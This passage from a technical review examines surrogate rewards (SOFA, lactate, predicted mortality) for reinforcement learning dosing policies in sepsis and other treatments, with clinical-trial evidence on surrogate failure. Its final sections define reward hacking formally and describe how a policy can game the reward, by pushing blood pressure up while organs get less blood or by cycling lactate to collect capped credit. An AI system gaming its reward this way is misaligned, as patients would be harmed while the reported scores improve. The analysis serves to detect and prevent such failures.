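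Suppose a clinician starts norepinephrine in a patient with low blood pressure and the pressure returns to normal. The circulation score rises by at least 2 points. A 2-point rise lowers the reward by 0.25 under the 2017 weights and by 2 under those of Wang and colleagues. SOFA does not count fluids, so if fluid had restored the pressure instead, the score would have fallen by 1. The reward is therefore higher for fluid than for vasopressors, whether or not the designer intended this.

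Scoring the circulation by blood pressure alone would remove this bias but hide how ill the patient is. Someone who needs a high dose of norepinephrine to keep a normal pressure is in serious danger, which is why SOFA counts the dose. A designer can leave the dose out of the reward but keep it in the patient's state, where it helps to predict what happens next. The reward would then favor restoring pressure, but something else would have to discourage unnecessary vasopressor use.

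An explicit penalty for the drug can supply that reason. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* subtracts a penalty for vasopressor use from its smoothed SOFA reward, and treats lactate separately as a safety limit. A drug penalty is justified if the drug causes harm that the other reward terms don't capture, and its size should reflect that harm. If the smoothed score still includes SOFA's points for vasopressors, the policy is penalized twice for the same dose.

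### Missing and outdated measurements

Monitors record blood pressure continuously, but a lactate result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. Many 4-hour steps therefore have no new lactate value. The reward formula still requires one, so the method for filling gaps partly determines the reward.

Consider a patient with a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L at the start and 2.0 mmol/L sixteen hours later, and no test in between. There are two common ways to fill the gap, and the 2017 formula gives them very different lactate rewards:

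| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the last value forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.93 | +1.93 |
| Draw a straight line between readings | +0.92 | +0.92 | +0.92 | +0.92 | +3.70 |

Carrying the value forward gives all the credit to the dose before the second test, even if an earlier dose brought lactate down. Linear interpolation spreads the credit evenly and, because of the tanh cap, nearly doubles the total. It also uses a future test result, so if the interpolated value is included in the patient's state, the algorithm can learn from which way lactate is about to move, which no clinician would have known.

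Tan and colleagues carry values forward and add the time since the last measurement to the patient's state. Adding this time lets the algorithm tell a fresh result from an old one when it chooses a dose, but it does not correct a reward calculated from the old one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues use both methods from the table within set time limits, then discard any 4-hour window that lacks a heparin dose or a measurement needed for SOFA. This avoids inventing rewards, but closely monitored patients tend to be sicker and have more complete records, so the remaining data may not represent everyone who would receive the treatment.

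*A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reuses the 2017 formula and uses K-nearest neighbours to fill incomplete segments from the most similar ones in the data. When a lactate value is filled in this way, the calculated change in lactate partly reflects differences between the patient and those whose data supplied the estimate.

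*medR* gives a missing measurement a neutral score of 0.5. If nobody repeats a lactate test, a healthy patient who scored 0.9 drops to 0.5, and a sick patient who scored 0.1 rises to 0.5.

Severity scores can be out of date even when no measurements are missing. The *medR* code uses a SOFA variable called "sofa_24hours". In the standard tables derived from MIMIC-IV, this is the sum of each organ system's worst score over the previous 24 hours. One bad reading therefore stays in the score for up to six 4-hour steps. When it drops out, the score improves, and whatever dose the patient received at that time is rewarded.

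Filling gaps between lactate measurements cannot recover the values that were never measured. A cautious designer can wait for a new lactate result before calculating the reward, then divide that reward among the doses given since the previous result. It also helps to report how many steps had real measurements at both ends, because a reward based mainly on filled-in values partly reflects the filling method.

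### Rewards from a risk model

Researchers who choose the weights by hand need a reason to make one SOFA point worth 0.125 rather than 1. A risk model avoids that choice by learning from past patients how strongly each measurement predicts death. The reward is then the fall in predicted risk from one step to the next.

*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains a small neural network to predict the probability of death, *p*, from the patient's current measurements. It defines the reward through the log odds:

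$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}$$

The predicted probabilities varied only over a small range, and converting them to log odds spread them out. The rewards lay between −3 and 3 across more than 186,000 recorded steps.

This choice of scale changes what the policy is trained to achieve. A fall in risk from 10% to 5% earns 0.75 points, while a fall from 50% to 45% earns 0.20, although both would save five lives per hundred patients. The log-odds scale can also give a higher reward to a treatment with higher expected mortality. Suppose that one treatment leaves every patient with a 10% risk, while another leaves half of them with 1% and the other half with 30%, for an average of 15.5%. The second treatment has the lower average log odds, −2.72 against −2.20, so it receives the higher reward. A designer who wants to minimise deaths should use the change in probability,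 even if the resulting rewards are small.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues did use the probability itself in their 2021 study of sepsis. Their model, built from many decision trees, predicted death better than SOFA did. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that it ranks a patient who will die above one who will survive about 85% of the time. The most important measurements were the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score for consciousness), urea in the blood, bilirubin and lactate. Adding this reward to one for survival reduced the policy's average fluid recommendation from 485 to 419 mL per 4 hours, but this reduction does not show whether patients would benefit from less fluid.

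In *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) use the level of risk instead of the change in risk. On the advice of clinicians, they use the log odds of death in hospital as a penalty at each step and add up the penalties over the next 20 hours. They train the risk model on a separate part of the data so that the policy does not learn from a reward fitted to the same patients.

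Risk models can misjudge a new policy however well they predict outcomes under past care. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that the likelihood of death may be different under the new policy. The model learns what happened to patients with certain measurements when clinicians treated them in the usual way. If low blood pressure rarely led to death because clinicians quickly gave vasopressors, the model will rate low pressure as fairly safe. The risk estimate used to judge a policy that withholds vasopressors would then assume that patients receive them.

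A risk model also weights measurements by how well they predict death, not by how much a patient gains when treatment changes them. Hand-written weights have the same problem, but a researcher can set a weight to zero when there is reason to doubt the measurement.

### Surrogates for other treatments

Outside sepsis, an obvious surrogate is the measurement that clinicians already use to adjust the treatment, such as blood glucose for insulin, clotting time for heparin, and haemoglobin for anaemia drugs in kidney disease. A reward based on any of these needs a target range, since too much insulin causes dangerously low glucose and too much heparin causes bleeding. For dialysis, the kidneys' filtration rate can be a misleading reward because laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine in the blood. Dialysis removes creatinine, so the estimate can improve even if the kidneys do not.

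Liu, Zhou and colleagues based their reward for heparin treatment on the SOFA score instead of clotting time. SOFA is closer to what matters to the patient because it reflects whether the organs are recovering, while clotting time shows only whether the drug is acting. But many things besides heparin affect SOFA, so the algorithm needs more data to detect the drug's contribution.

HIV treatment offers a more detailed example. Parbhoo and colleagues used records from 32,960 patients, with measurements about every six months and 312 possible drug combinations. Their reward combines the viral load *V*, the count *C* of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys), and the number *M* of mutations in the virus:

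$$r_t = \begin{cases} -0.7\log V_t + 0.6\log C_t - 0.2\,M_t & \text{if the virus is detectable}\\ 5 + 0.6\log C_t - 0.2\,M_t & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

Mutations lower the reward because they can make the virus resistant and reduce future treatment options. Parbhoo and colleagues gave viral load more weight than the CD4 count because it often signals treatment failure earlier. They also tested other weightings.

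The bonus of 5 outweighs both measurements, even though their coefficients of 0.7 and 0.6 make them look almost equally important. With logarithms to base 10, going from 50 copies/mL to an undetectable viral load adds about 6.2 points, while doubling the CD4 count adds 0.18. As with SOFA and lactate, a designer has to calculate the reward for realistic patients to see the relative importance of the terms.

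| Treatment | Surrogate | Form of the reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | SOFA and lactate | Change, with a cap on lactate | Raghu and colleagues |
| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | NEWS2 | Level after each step | Tan and colleagues |
| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | Predicted log odds of death | Change | *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* |
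| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | Predicted probability of death | Change | Liu, Greenstein and colleagues |
| Fluids, vasopressors, sedation and ventilation for sepsis | Predicted log odds of death | Level | Parbhoo and colleagues |
| Heparin for sepsis after surgery | SOFA, in whole points or smoothed | Change | Liu, Zhou and colleagues |
| Drug combinations for HIV | Viral load, CD4 count and mutations | Level, with a bonus for undetectable virus | Parbhoo and colleagues |

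### What recent papers use

The 2017 formula remains in use. Wu and colleagues applied it in 2026 with the original coefficients, and Tan and colleagues compared a reward learned from clinical notes with baselines that included a SOFA and lactate reward. Other papers from 2025 and 2026, including the work on heparin and both papers on simulated patients, keep SOFA but replace its whole-number points with smooth curves. *medR* combines SOFA with scores for several other measurements, while NEWS2 provides a simpler level reward.

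*Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses severity scores to learn patient states rather than as rewards. A neural network condenses the patient's history into a state, and its training favours states that correlate with the severity scores SOFA, SAPS-II and OASIS. This gives the algorithm a better description of how ill the patient is. The only reward is +1 for survival or −1 for death at the end of the episode.

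## Testing whether a surrogate stands in for the true outcome

A carefully written formula can still reward the wrong thing, since a drug can lower a patient's lactate without improving the patient's chance of survival. Clinical trialists have studied this problem since the 1980s, because they also want to use outcomes that they can measure sooner than death and in fewer patients.

### Prentice's criteria

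The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). By his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out the conditions he derived from this. With death as the true outcome, they are:

1. The surrogate predicts death.
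2. Patients with the same surrogate history have the same risk of death whichever treatment they received.
3. Any effect of treatment on the surrogate changes the average risk of death.

Equal risk at the same surrogate values is the most demanding of these. Prentice wrote it for rates of death over time. For a single yes-or-no outcome, with *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment, it becomes:

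$$P(\text{death} \mid S, Z) = P(\text{death} \mid S)$$

For lactate to stand in for death, patients with the same change in lactate must have the same risk of death whichever drug they received. A drug that lowers lactate but also causes fatal heart rhythms fails this condition, because patients on the drug die more often than others with the same change in lactate.

Researchers have trouble confirming this condition even in a randomised trial. They have to show that a difference does not exist, and a small trial can easily miss one. Even with randomisation, other factors can still influence both the surrogate and the outcome, because clinicians measure the surrogate after treatment begins (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial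 reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice".

Hospital records make the check even harder. Of two patients with the same blood pressure, the one who needs norepinephrine to maintain it is usually sicker and more likely to die. Blood pressure would then fail Prentice's condition even if norepinephrine did no harm.

### The surrogate paradox

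A treatment can improve a surrogate that strongly predicts survival and still kill more patients than it saves. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) examines how it arises. The invented figures below illustrate it for a drug that raises blood pressure.

| | Patients who reach the target pressure | Deaths among those who reach it | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
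|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Treated | 80% | 30% | 50% | 34% |

In both groups, patients who reached the target died less often than those who didn't, and the drug helped many more patients reach it. If the drug had worked only through blood pressure, mortality would have fallen to 24%, since 80% of patients would have had a 20% risk of death and the other 20% a 40% risk. But the drug also raised the risk by 10 percentage points whether or not patients reached the target, so mortality rose to 34%. An algorithm rewarded for reaching the target pressure would recommend this drug for everyone.

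In this example, the drug has a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe two other ways in which the paradox can occur:

- **Confounding.** Something else affects both the surrogate and survival. A severe infection raises lactate and also kills patients by other routes, so lactate would predict death even if lowering it did nothing for anyone.
- **Effects on different patients.** The treatment improves the surrogate in some patients, while the surrogate matters for the survival of others. Suppose a drug raises pressure by 5 mmHg in 90 mildly ill patients who would have survived anyway, and lowers it by 15 mmHg in 10 patients in deep shock. Average pressure rises by 3 mmHg, but some of the 10 may die as a result.

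The last case is a particular concern for treatment policies because they give different doses to different patients. A policy can raise the average reward by treating the patients whose measurements respond most easily, who may not be the ones who would benefit most.

### Patient-level and trial-level evidence

Patient-level surrogacy means that a surrogate predicts death in individual patients, and a single set of hospital records is enough to test it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers also need trial-level surrogacy to justify replacing the true outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome.

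Testing whether a surrogate stands in for the true outcome requires several randomised trials that measured both. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the true outcome, to 1, where it would allow perfect prediction.

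Patient-level and trial-level evidence can differ widely, as they do in breast cancer. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the tissue samples taken at surgery contain no remaining cancer, they have had a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues report an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events such as relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But a drug's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on long-term outcomes (trial-level R² of 0.03).

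Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer. Across 8 trials with 21,480 patients, treatment effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Both surrogates looked strong at the patient level, so patient-level evidence alone could not have shown which was better.

Such mismatches can arise from harmful side effects and confounding, but also because doctors see the surrogate and react to it, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important reason. If patients who respond poorly to the first drug then receive more aggressive treatment, the final difference in survival may disappear. The same feedback occurs in intensive care, where a lactate that stays high may prompt doctors to look for an undrained abscess or change the antibiotic. A policy that chooses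 only fluids and vasopressors includes neither action. The recorded link between lactate and death therefore depends partly on what clinicians did about high lactate.

A surrogate can also become less predictive of the true outcome as care changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was an excellent surrogate for survival when few treatments existed for use after progression, with an R² of 0.98 in 10 trials. A more recent analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of treatments after progression may weaken such relationships. They also warn that results from existing drugs may not apply to a drug that works differently.

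### How much reassurance a good R² gives

Even with a high R², a surrogate can mislead when treatment effects are small. Suppose that, across many treatments, the effects on the surrogate and the outcome are normally distributed with mean zero and a correlation of 0.9, for an R² of 0.81. About 14% of the treatments that improve the surrogate would still make the outcome worse.

Weir and Taylor describe a practical way to allow for this, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which one can conclude that the true outcome also improves. If the threshold for a score were 2 points, a half-point improvement would not be good evidence that a drug improves the true outcome.

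Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use past trials to estimate the probability that a new trial will show benefit on the surrogate but harm on the true outcome. They let this probability vary between groups of patients. This matters because a surrogate that is safe on average may mislead in one subgroup.

Two recent papers consider a situation closer to that of a learned policy, in which a new study measures the surrogate but not the outcome. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, use one earlier study that measured both to examine how far the relationship between them would have to shift before the paradox became plausible. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend this to several earlier studies. Neither method assumes that the relationship stays the same in the new study.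 Both were written for clinical trials, and applying them to records in which clinicians chose the doses would require additional assumptions about those choices.

### Trials in which the surrogate misled

The best-known failure of a surrogate is the suppression of premature heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who have these beats frequently are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial assigned 755 patients to one of the drugs and 743 to placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

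A follow-up trial of another drug, ethmozine, also ended early because of excess deaths. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the deaths occurred even though the drugs suppressed the premature beats. The drugs also caused fatal rhythms, but a policy rewarded for fewer premature beats would still have chosen them over no treatment.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also cautions against applying CAST's result too widely. The trial enrolled a particular high-risk group, but doctors later extended its result to many other heart conditions. A surrogate's validity depends on the treatment and the patients, so a designer can't establish it or rule it out by citing one success or failure from another field.

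Four large trials compared strategies for adjusting treatment towards a target, which is closer to what a treatment policy does. ACCORD and NICE-SUGAR tested tight control of blood glucose. CHOIR and TREAT tested whether drugs that raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, help people with chronic kidney disease.

| Trial | Patients | More ambitious target | Comparison | Outcome, ambitious target against comparison |
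|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD (2008) | 10,251 with type 2 diabetes | Glycated haemoglobin below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% | Deaths: 5.0% against 4.0% |
| NICE-SUGAR (2009) | 6,104 in intensive care | Glucose 4.5–6.0 mmol/L | 10.0 mmol/L or less | Deaths within 90 days: 27.5% against 24.9% |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 with kidney disease | Haemoglobin 13.5 g/dL | 11.3 g/dL | Death, heart attack, stroke or admission for heart failure: 17.5% against 13.5% |
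| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with kidney disease and diabetes | Haemoglobin 13 g/dL | Placebo, with the drug only below 9 g/dL | Stroke: 5.0% against 2.6% |

Glycated haemoglobin reflects average glucose over roughly three months. In all four trials, the ambitious strategy moved the measurement in the intended direction, but patients did worse on an outcome that mattered. The results for death are less uniform than they may appear from the table. Mortality in TREAT was similar in the two groups, and the excess of deaths in CHOIR was small enough that it could be due to chance.

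NICE-SUGAR is the most relevant trial for intensive care policies. More patients died under tight glucose control, even though glucose looks like an ideal surrogate because high levels predict death in critically ill patients and nurses can lower them within hours by adjusting insulin. Severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in glucose, affected 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others. Either the target was too low or the treatment needed to reach it did too much damage. The trial does not show that glucose is irrelevant, since both groups received insulin when their glucose was too high. A reward with a bell curve centred on 5 mmol/L would have favoured tight control.

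Patients in the trials who had a higher haemoglobin target also received more of the drug, so either the higher haemoglobin or the extra drug could have caused the strokes. The distinction hardly matters for designing a reward, because a policy can only reach the target by giving the drug.

### Lactate as a target

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK (2019) tested using lactate to guide treatment, much as a reward would. The trial enrolled 424 patients with early septic shock in five South American countries. In one group, clinicians adjusted treatment to return lactate to normal or lower it by at least 20% every two hours. In the other, they aimed for a normal capillary refill time, the time colour takes to return to a fingertip after someone presses it.

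By day 28, 43.4% of the lactate group and 34.9% of the capillary refill group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.75 in favour of capillary refill (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.02), so the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The lactate group received about 400 mL more fluid in the first eight hours. A plausible explanation is that lactate falls slowly even after the circulation has recovered, so clinicians waiting for it to fall kept giving fluid that patients no longer needed.

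Its successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025), compared a strategy based on capillary refill with usual care in nearly 1,500 patients. The capillary refill strategy did better on the main outcome, which combined death, time on organ support and length of hospital stay. This was mainly because patients spent less time on organ support, and mortality was almost the same in both groups. Because the trial used usual care as the comparison, it did not retest lactate as a target.

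Neither trial shows whether effects on lactate predict effects on mortality. Establishing that would take many trials of different treatments. The two trials weaken the case for rewarding every fall in lactate, because the one large comparison of lactate with another bedside target tended to favour the other target. Lactate also rises for reasons other than a shortage of oxygen. Adrenaline, a vasopressor that some hospitals use in septic shock, directly increases lactate production. A lactate reward would therefore penalise adrenaline relative to norepinephrine, whether or not patients fared worse on it.

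### SOFA as a trial surrogate

SOFA has better trial-level evidence. Many studies have found that it predicts death fairly well, although its developers did not primarily intend it to predict outcomes, according to *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality*. *The SOFA score* reports that the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in organ dysfunction scores as a valid endpoint in exploratory sepsis trials.

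de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017), in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, asked whether treatments that improve SOFA also reduce deaths. They collected 87 randomised trials in intensive care that reported both, of which 35 enrolled patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. For each trial, they compared the treatment's effect on SOFA with its effect on mortality.

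| Form of SOFA | Trials | Share of the effect on mortality explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 3% |
| Change from the starting score | 25 | 32% |

Many trials that reported the SOFA score on a fixed day found a better score but higher mortality, or the reverse. Effects on the change in score agreed with effects on mortality more often, so de Grooth and colleagues recommend using the change.

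The gap between 3% and 32% probably exaggerates how much better the change in score is than the score on a fixed day. In a randomised trial, both groups start with similar scores on average, so the treatment's effect on the change should be about the same as its effect on the later score. Adjusting the fixed-day results for differences in starting scores did not improve them. The two percentages also come largely from different trials, and half of the trials had 64 patients or fewer. Some of the gap may therefore be due to which trials reported which measure.

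Even an R² of 0.32 leaves most of the variation in mortality effects unexplained. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, with average effects of zero, nearly a third of treatments that improve SOFA would increase mortality. SOFA is therefore much better than chance at predicting whether a treatment reduces mortality, but it is a weak basis for choosing doses on its own.

De Grooth and colleagues write that a 1-point difference in the change in SOFA corresponds to an odds ratio for death of 2. But their regression measured SOFA effects in standard deviations, and they give the standard deviation as 2.64 points, so one point would correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.3. At 28% mortality, the median in these trials, a one-point improvement would correspond to mortality of about 23%, rather than the 16% that an odds ratio of 2 implies. A reward designer who uses the published figure to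 weigh SOFA against survival would overvalue SOFA.

These results apply to changes over days, whereas rewards in sepsis studies usually cover 4 hours. Without discounting, the 4-hour changes add up to the change over the whole episode, so the return is closer than any single reward to what de Grooth and colleagues tested. The evidence does not show that a 4-hour change identifies a good dose.

Deaths can also distort average scores. Suppose five patients have a SOFA score of 14 and five have a score of 6, for an average of 10. If three of the patients with a score of 14 die and receive no further score, the average among the remaining seven is 8.3, although nobody has improved. De Grooth and colleagues recommend giving patients who die a score of 24 or carrying forward their last score. Giving the three who died a score of 24 would raise the average to 13. A reward based on SOFA needs a similar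 rule for the step in which a patient dies.

In 2025, an international group published SOFA-2, which keeps the six organ systems and the range of 0 to 24 but revises the thresholds and takes account of newer forms of organ support. The developers used data from millions of admissions to check how well it predicts death in intensive care. Their results support SOFA-2 at the patient level, but finding out whether it is a better surrogate would require repeating the comparison of treatment effects across trials. The 32% figure comes from the original score and may not hold for SOFA-2.

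### The plot of return against mortality

Reinforcement learning papers usually support their reward with a different check, a plot showing that patients with higher returns die less often. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes how to make one:

1. Estimate Q-values for the doses that physicians actually gave, assuming that physicians continue to choose the later doses.
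2. Sort the recorded steps into bins by Q-value.
3. Label each step 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived, and calculate the average for each bin.

If the reward is reasonable, mortality should fall as the Q-value rises. The paper also estimates the learned policy's return by off-policy evaluation and reads the corresponding mortality off the curve. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues make a similar inference from their own plot, writing that "a higher policy value corresponds to a lower expected mortality".

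The blood pressure example shows what can go wrong. Suppose clinicians gave the drug at random to 100 of 200 patients, and the reward is 1 for reaching the target pressure and 0 otherwise. Of the 130 patients who reach the target, 34 (26%) die, compared with 30 (43%) of the 70 who do not. The plot of death rate against reward slopes steeply downwards, as hoped.

A policy trained on this reward gives the drug to everyone, and 80% of patients reach the target. Under this policy 34% of patients would die, compared with 32% under the clinicians and 30% if nobody received the drug. Reading mortality off the plot gives an estimate of 29.5% for the policy. The estimate is wrong because the plot combines patients who reached the target in different ways, and the policy changes their proportions. This example has no sampling error or bias from sicker patients receiving more treatment.

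Real plots also mix patients of very different severity. A patient with a SOFA score of 2 has a higher expected return than one with a score of 18, almost regardless of the dose, and is less likely to die. This difference alone can produce a smooth downward curve, so the plot may show that sicker patients die more often without showing which doses help them.

Checking Q-values against mortality is partly circular when the reward includes survival. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues rewarded survival, so their Q-values were already estimates of survival. Plotting these values against mortality tests whether the algorithm learned to predict deaths, but the plot would look much the same if the added surrogate contributed nothing. A reward based on a mortality prediction model has a related problem. The model is fitted to predict death, so its correlation with death is not independent evidence that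 lowering the predicted risk saves patients.

*medDreamer* (2025), which trains policies for sepsis and mechanical ventilation on a learned model of how patients respond, still plots predicted mortality against expected return for several methods. For its own method, predicted mortality falls as the return rises, which the paper takes as a sign that the reward captures clinically meaningful outcomes. For Dreamer, one of the competing methods, predicted mortality in sepsis rises with the return.

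An upward slope like this means that something is wrong with the reward, the value estimates or both. A downward slope is much weaker evidence that they are sound, because this check can reveal a reward with the wrong sign or a badly trained network, but not a harmful treatment that improves the surrogate.

Researchers could make the plot more informative without new data. They could calculate the return from the surrogate terms alone, to remove the circularity, and compare only patients with a similar risk of death at the start of the episode. They could also draw separate curves for different doses. In the blood pressure example, the curve for treated patients would lie 10 percentage points above the curve for untreated patients, which violates Prentice's condition. In hospital records, such a gap could also mean that clinicians gave the drug to sicker patients, so researchers would need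 to investigate further before judging the drug.

In a simulation, researchers can count deaths under the new policy, so they don't need to test whether a surrogate stands in for mortality. *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) trained an algorithm to treat simulated sepsis with drugs that act on the immune system's signalling molecules. The paper judges the learned policy by mortality instead of return, on the grounds that the reward only guides the algorithm. Across 500 types of simulated patient, mortality was 46.0% without treatment and 0.8% under the learned policy. These figures are only as believable as the simulator, but they do measure the true outcome.

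### Questions to ask of a candidate surrogate

Judging whether a surrogate is safe to optimise requires clinical knowledge as well as statistics. VanderWeele proposed the first three questions below for this purpose, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets them out. The others follow from the trials and from how policies use rewards.

1. **Could the treatment harm patients without making the surrogate worse?** List the known harms of each drug and check whether the surrogate would register them.
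2. **Could something else explain why the surrogate predicts death?** Severity of illness is the usual suspect in intensive care.
3. **Could the treatment improve the surrogate in one group of patients while the surrogate matters for another?** Compare the effects by severity and not only on average.
4. **Have randomised trials of similar treatments measured both the surrogate and the true outcome?** If so, look at how often the two effects agreed and how large the surrogate effect had to be.
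5. **Did those trials cover the values and doses that the policy will seek?** Evidence that lowering glucose from 15 to 9 mmol/L helps would not support lowering it to 5.
6. **What else do clinicians do when they see a bad value?** If they respond with treatments outside the policy's control, the recorded link with death may not hold once the policy changes the value.

A surrogate is more reassuring when the answer to each of VanderWeele's three questions is "probably not". When lactate is the reward for giving fluids, the first two answers are less reassuring, because excess fluid can fill the lungs while lactate keeps falling, and severe infection both raises lactate and kills patients in other ways. Lactate may still help track a patient's progress, but a designer who uses it as a reward needs a separate measure of fluid overload.

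## How a policy can raise the surrogate without helping the patient

A drug that improves a surrogate while raising mortality is dangerous when people choose the doses. It is more dangerous when an algorithm chooses them, because the algorithm searches for whatever earns the most reward, including treatments that score well for reasons the designer never considered. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward as written goes up while the true outcome stays the same or gets worse.

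### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_S(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy π under the surrogate reward, and $J_T(\pi)$ its average return under the true outcome. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_S(\pi') > J_S(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_T(\pi') < J_T(\pi)$$

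Switching from π to π′ would then look like progress and leave patients worse off.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. In this example, a reward can safely omit rooms only if together they matter no more than any single room it includes. A reward based on lactate similarly omits the condition of the lungs, heart and kidneys.

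Almost every surrogate is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose doses at random in any proportions, a surrogate that is not hackable must either rank all policies exactly as the true outcome does or give them all the same value. The return is a weighted sum of how often a policy reaches each combination of state and dose, and the surrogate and the true outcome each have their own weights. Outside these two cases, some small change in those frequencies raises the surrogate's return and lowers the true outcome's.

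The result is more encouraging when the number of possible policies is finite. For this case, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. The corrected theorem shows that, under a mild condition, every true reward has at least one useful surrogate that is not hackable and does not simply copy the true reward's ranking of policies. It can apply to a grid of 25 doses and 750 states, which has finitely many non-random policies (25^750), but it does not show that lactate is such a surrogate.

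*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the learned policy with an existing one, called the base policy. In hospital records, the natural choice of base policy is the clinicians' behaviour policy. The surrogate must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces, since otherwise it would be a poor surrogate from the start. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the surrogate does worse than the base policy on the true outcome. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

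The invented blood pressure drug example meets this definition, because the reward correlated with survival under the clinicians' policy, but the policy trained on it raised mortality from 32% to 34%. If mortality had stayed at 32%, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking. A hospital should still care about that case, because many patients would have received a drug without becoming more likely to survive.

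A treatment policy can fail like this for at least seven reasons. Five come from the reward itself. The other two, rare treatments and confounding by severity, come from estimating values from records, and they can lead an algorithm to a bad policy even when survival is the only reward. Neither is reward hacking in the strict sense, but both also produce a policy that has an excellent estimated return and does not help patients.

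### Treating the number

Mean arterial pressure is roughly the product of the blood flow from the heart and the resistance of the blood vessels. Vasopressors narrow the vessels, which raises the resistance. If a dose raises resistance by 30% and flow falls by 10%, pressure rises by 17%, for example from 62 to 73 mmHg, while the organs receive less blood. If the reward is +1 for every step with a pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg, a policy gains reward by giving this dose.

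*medR* warns that such a reward would probably encourage treatments that directly raise blood pressure, but does not test the claim. The best evidence that treating patients to reach a target measurement can harm them comes from trials such as NICE-SUGAR. Those trials tested human-designed strategies, not learned policies, but an algorithm with the same target would also be rewarded for reaching it.

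One sign of this problem is that the policy recommends more of the drug that acts directly on the rewarded measurement. This sign is not enough on its own, because the AI Clinician also recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave, even though its reward contained only survival. A stronger sign is that, among patients who received the recommended doses, the rewarded measurement improved but related measurements outside the reward did not. If the rewarded measurement is blood pressure, the related ones could be urine output and capillary refill time.

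### Cycling

Because the 2017 formula caps each change in lactate, a sharp rise followed by a slow return to the starting value earns a positive total. For a rise of 4 mmol/L and four falls of 1 mmol/L, it is:

$$-2\tanh(4) + 4 \times 2\tanh(1) \approx -2.00 + 6.09 = +4.09$$

An 18-step episode has room for three such cycles, which together add about 12.3 points. Raghu and colleagues gave 15 points for survival and −15 for death, so each percentage-point rise in mortality lowers the expected terminal reward by 0.3 points. A single cycle, at about 4.1 points, would therefore offset a rise in mortality of almost 14 percentage points.

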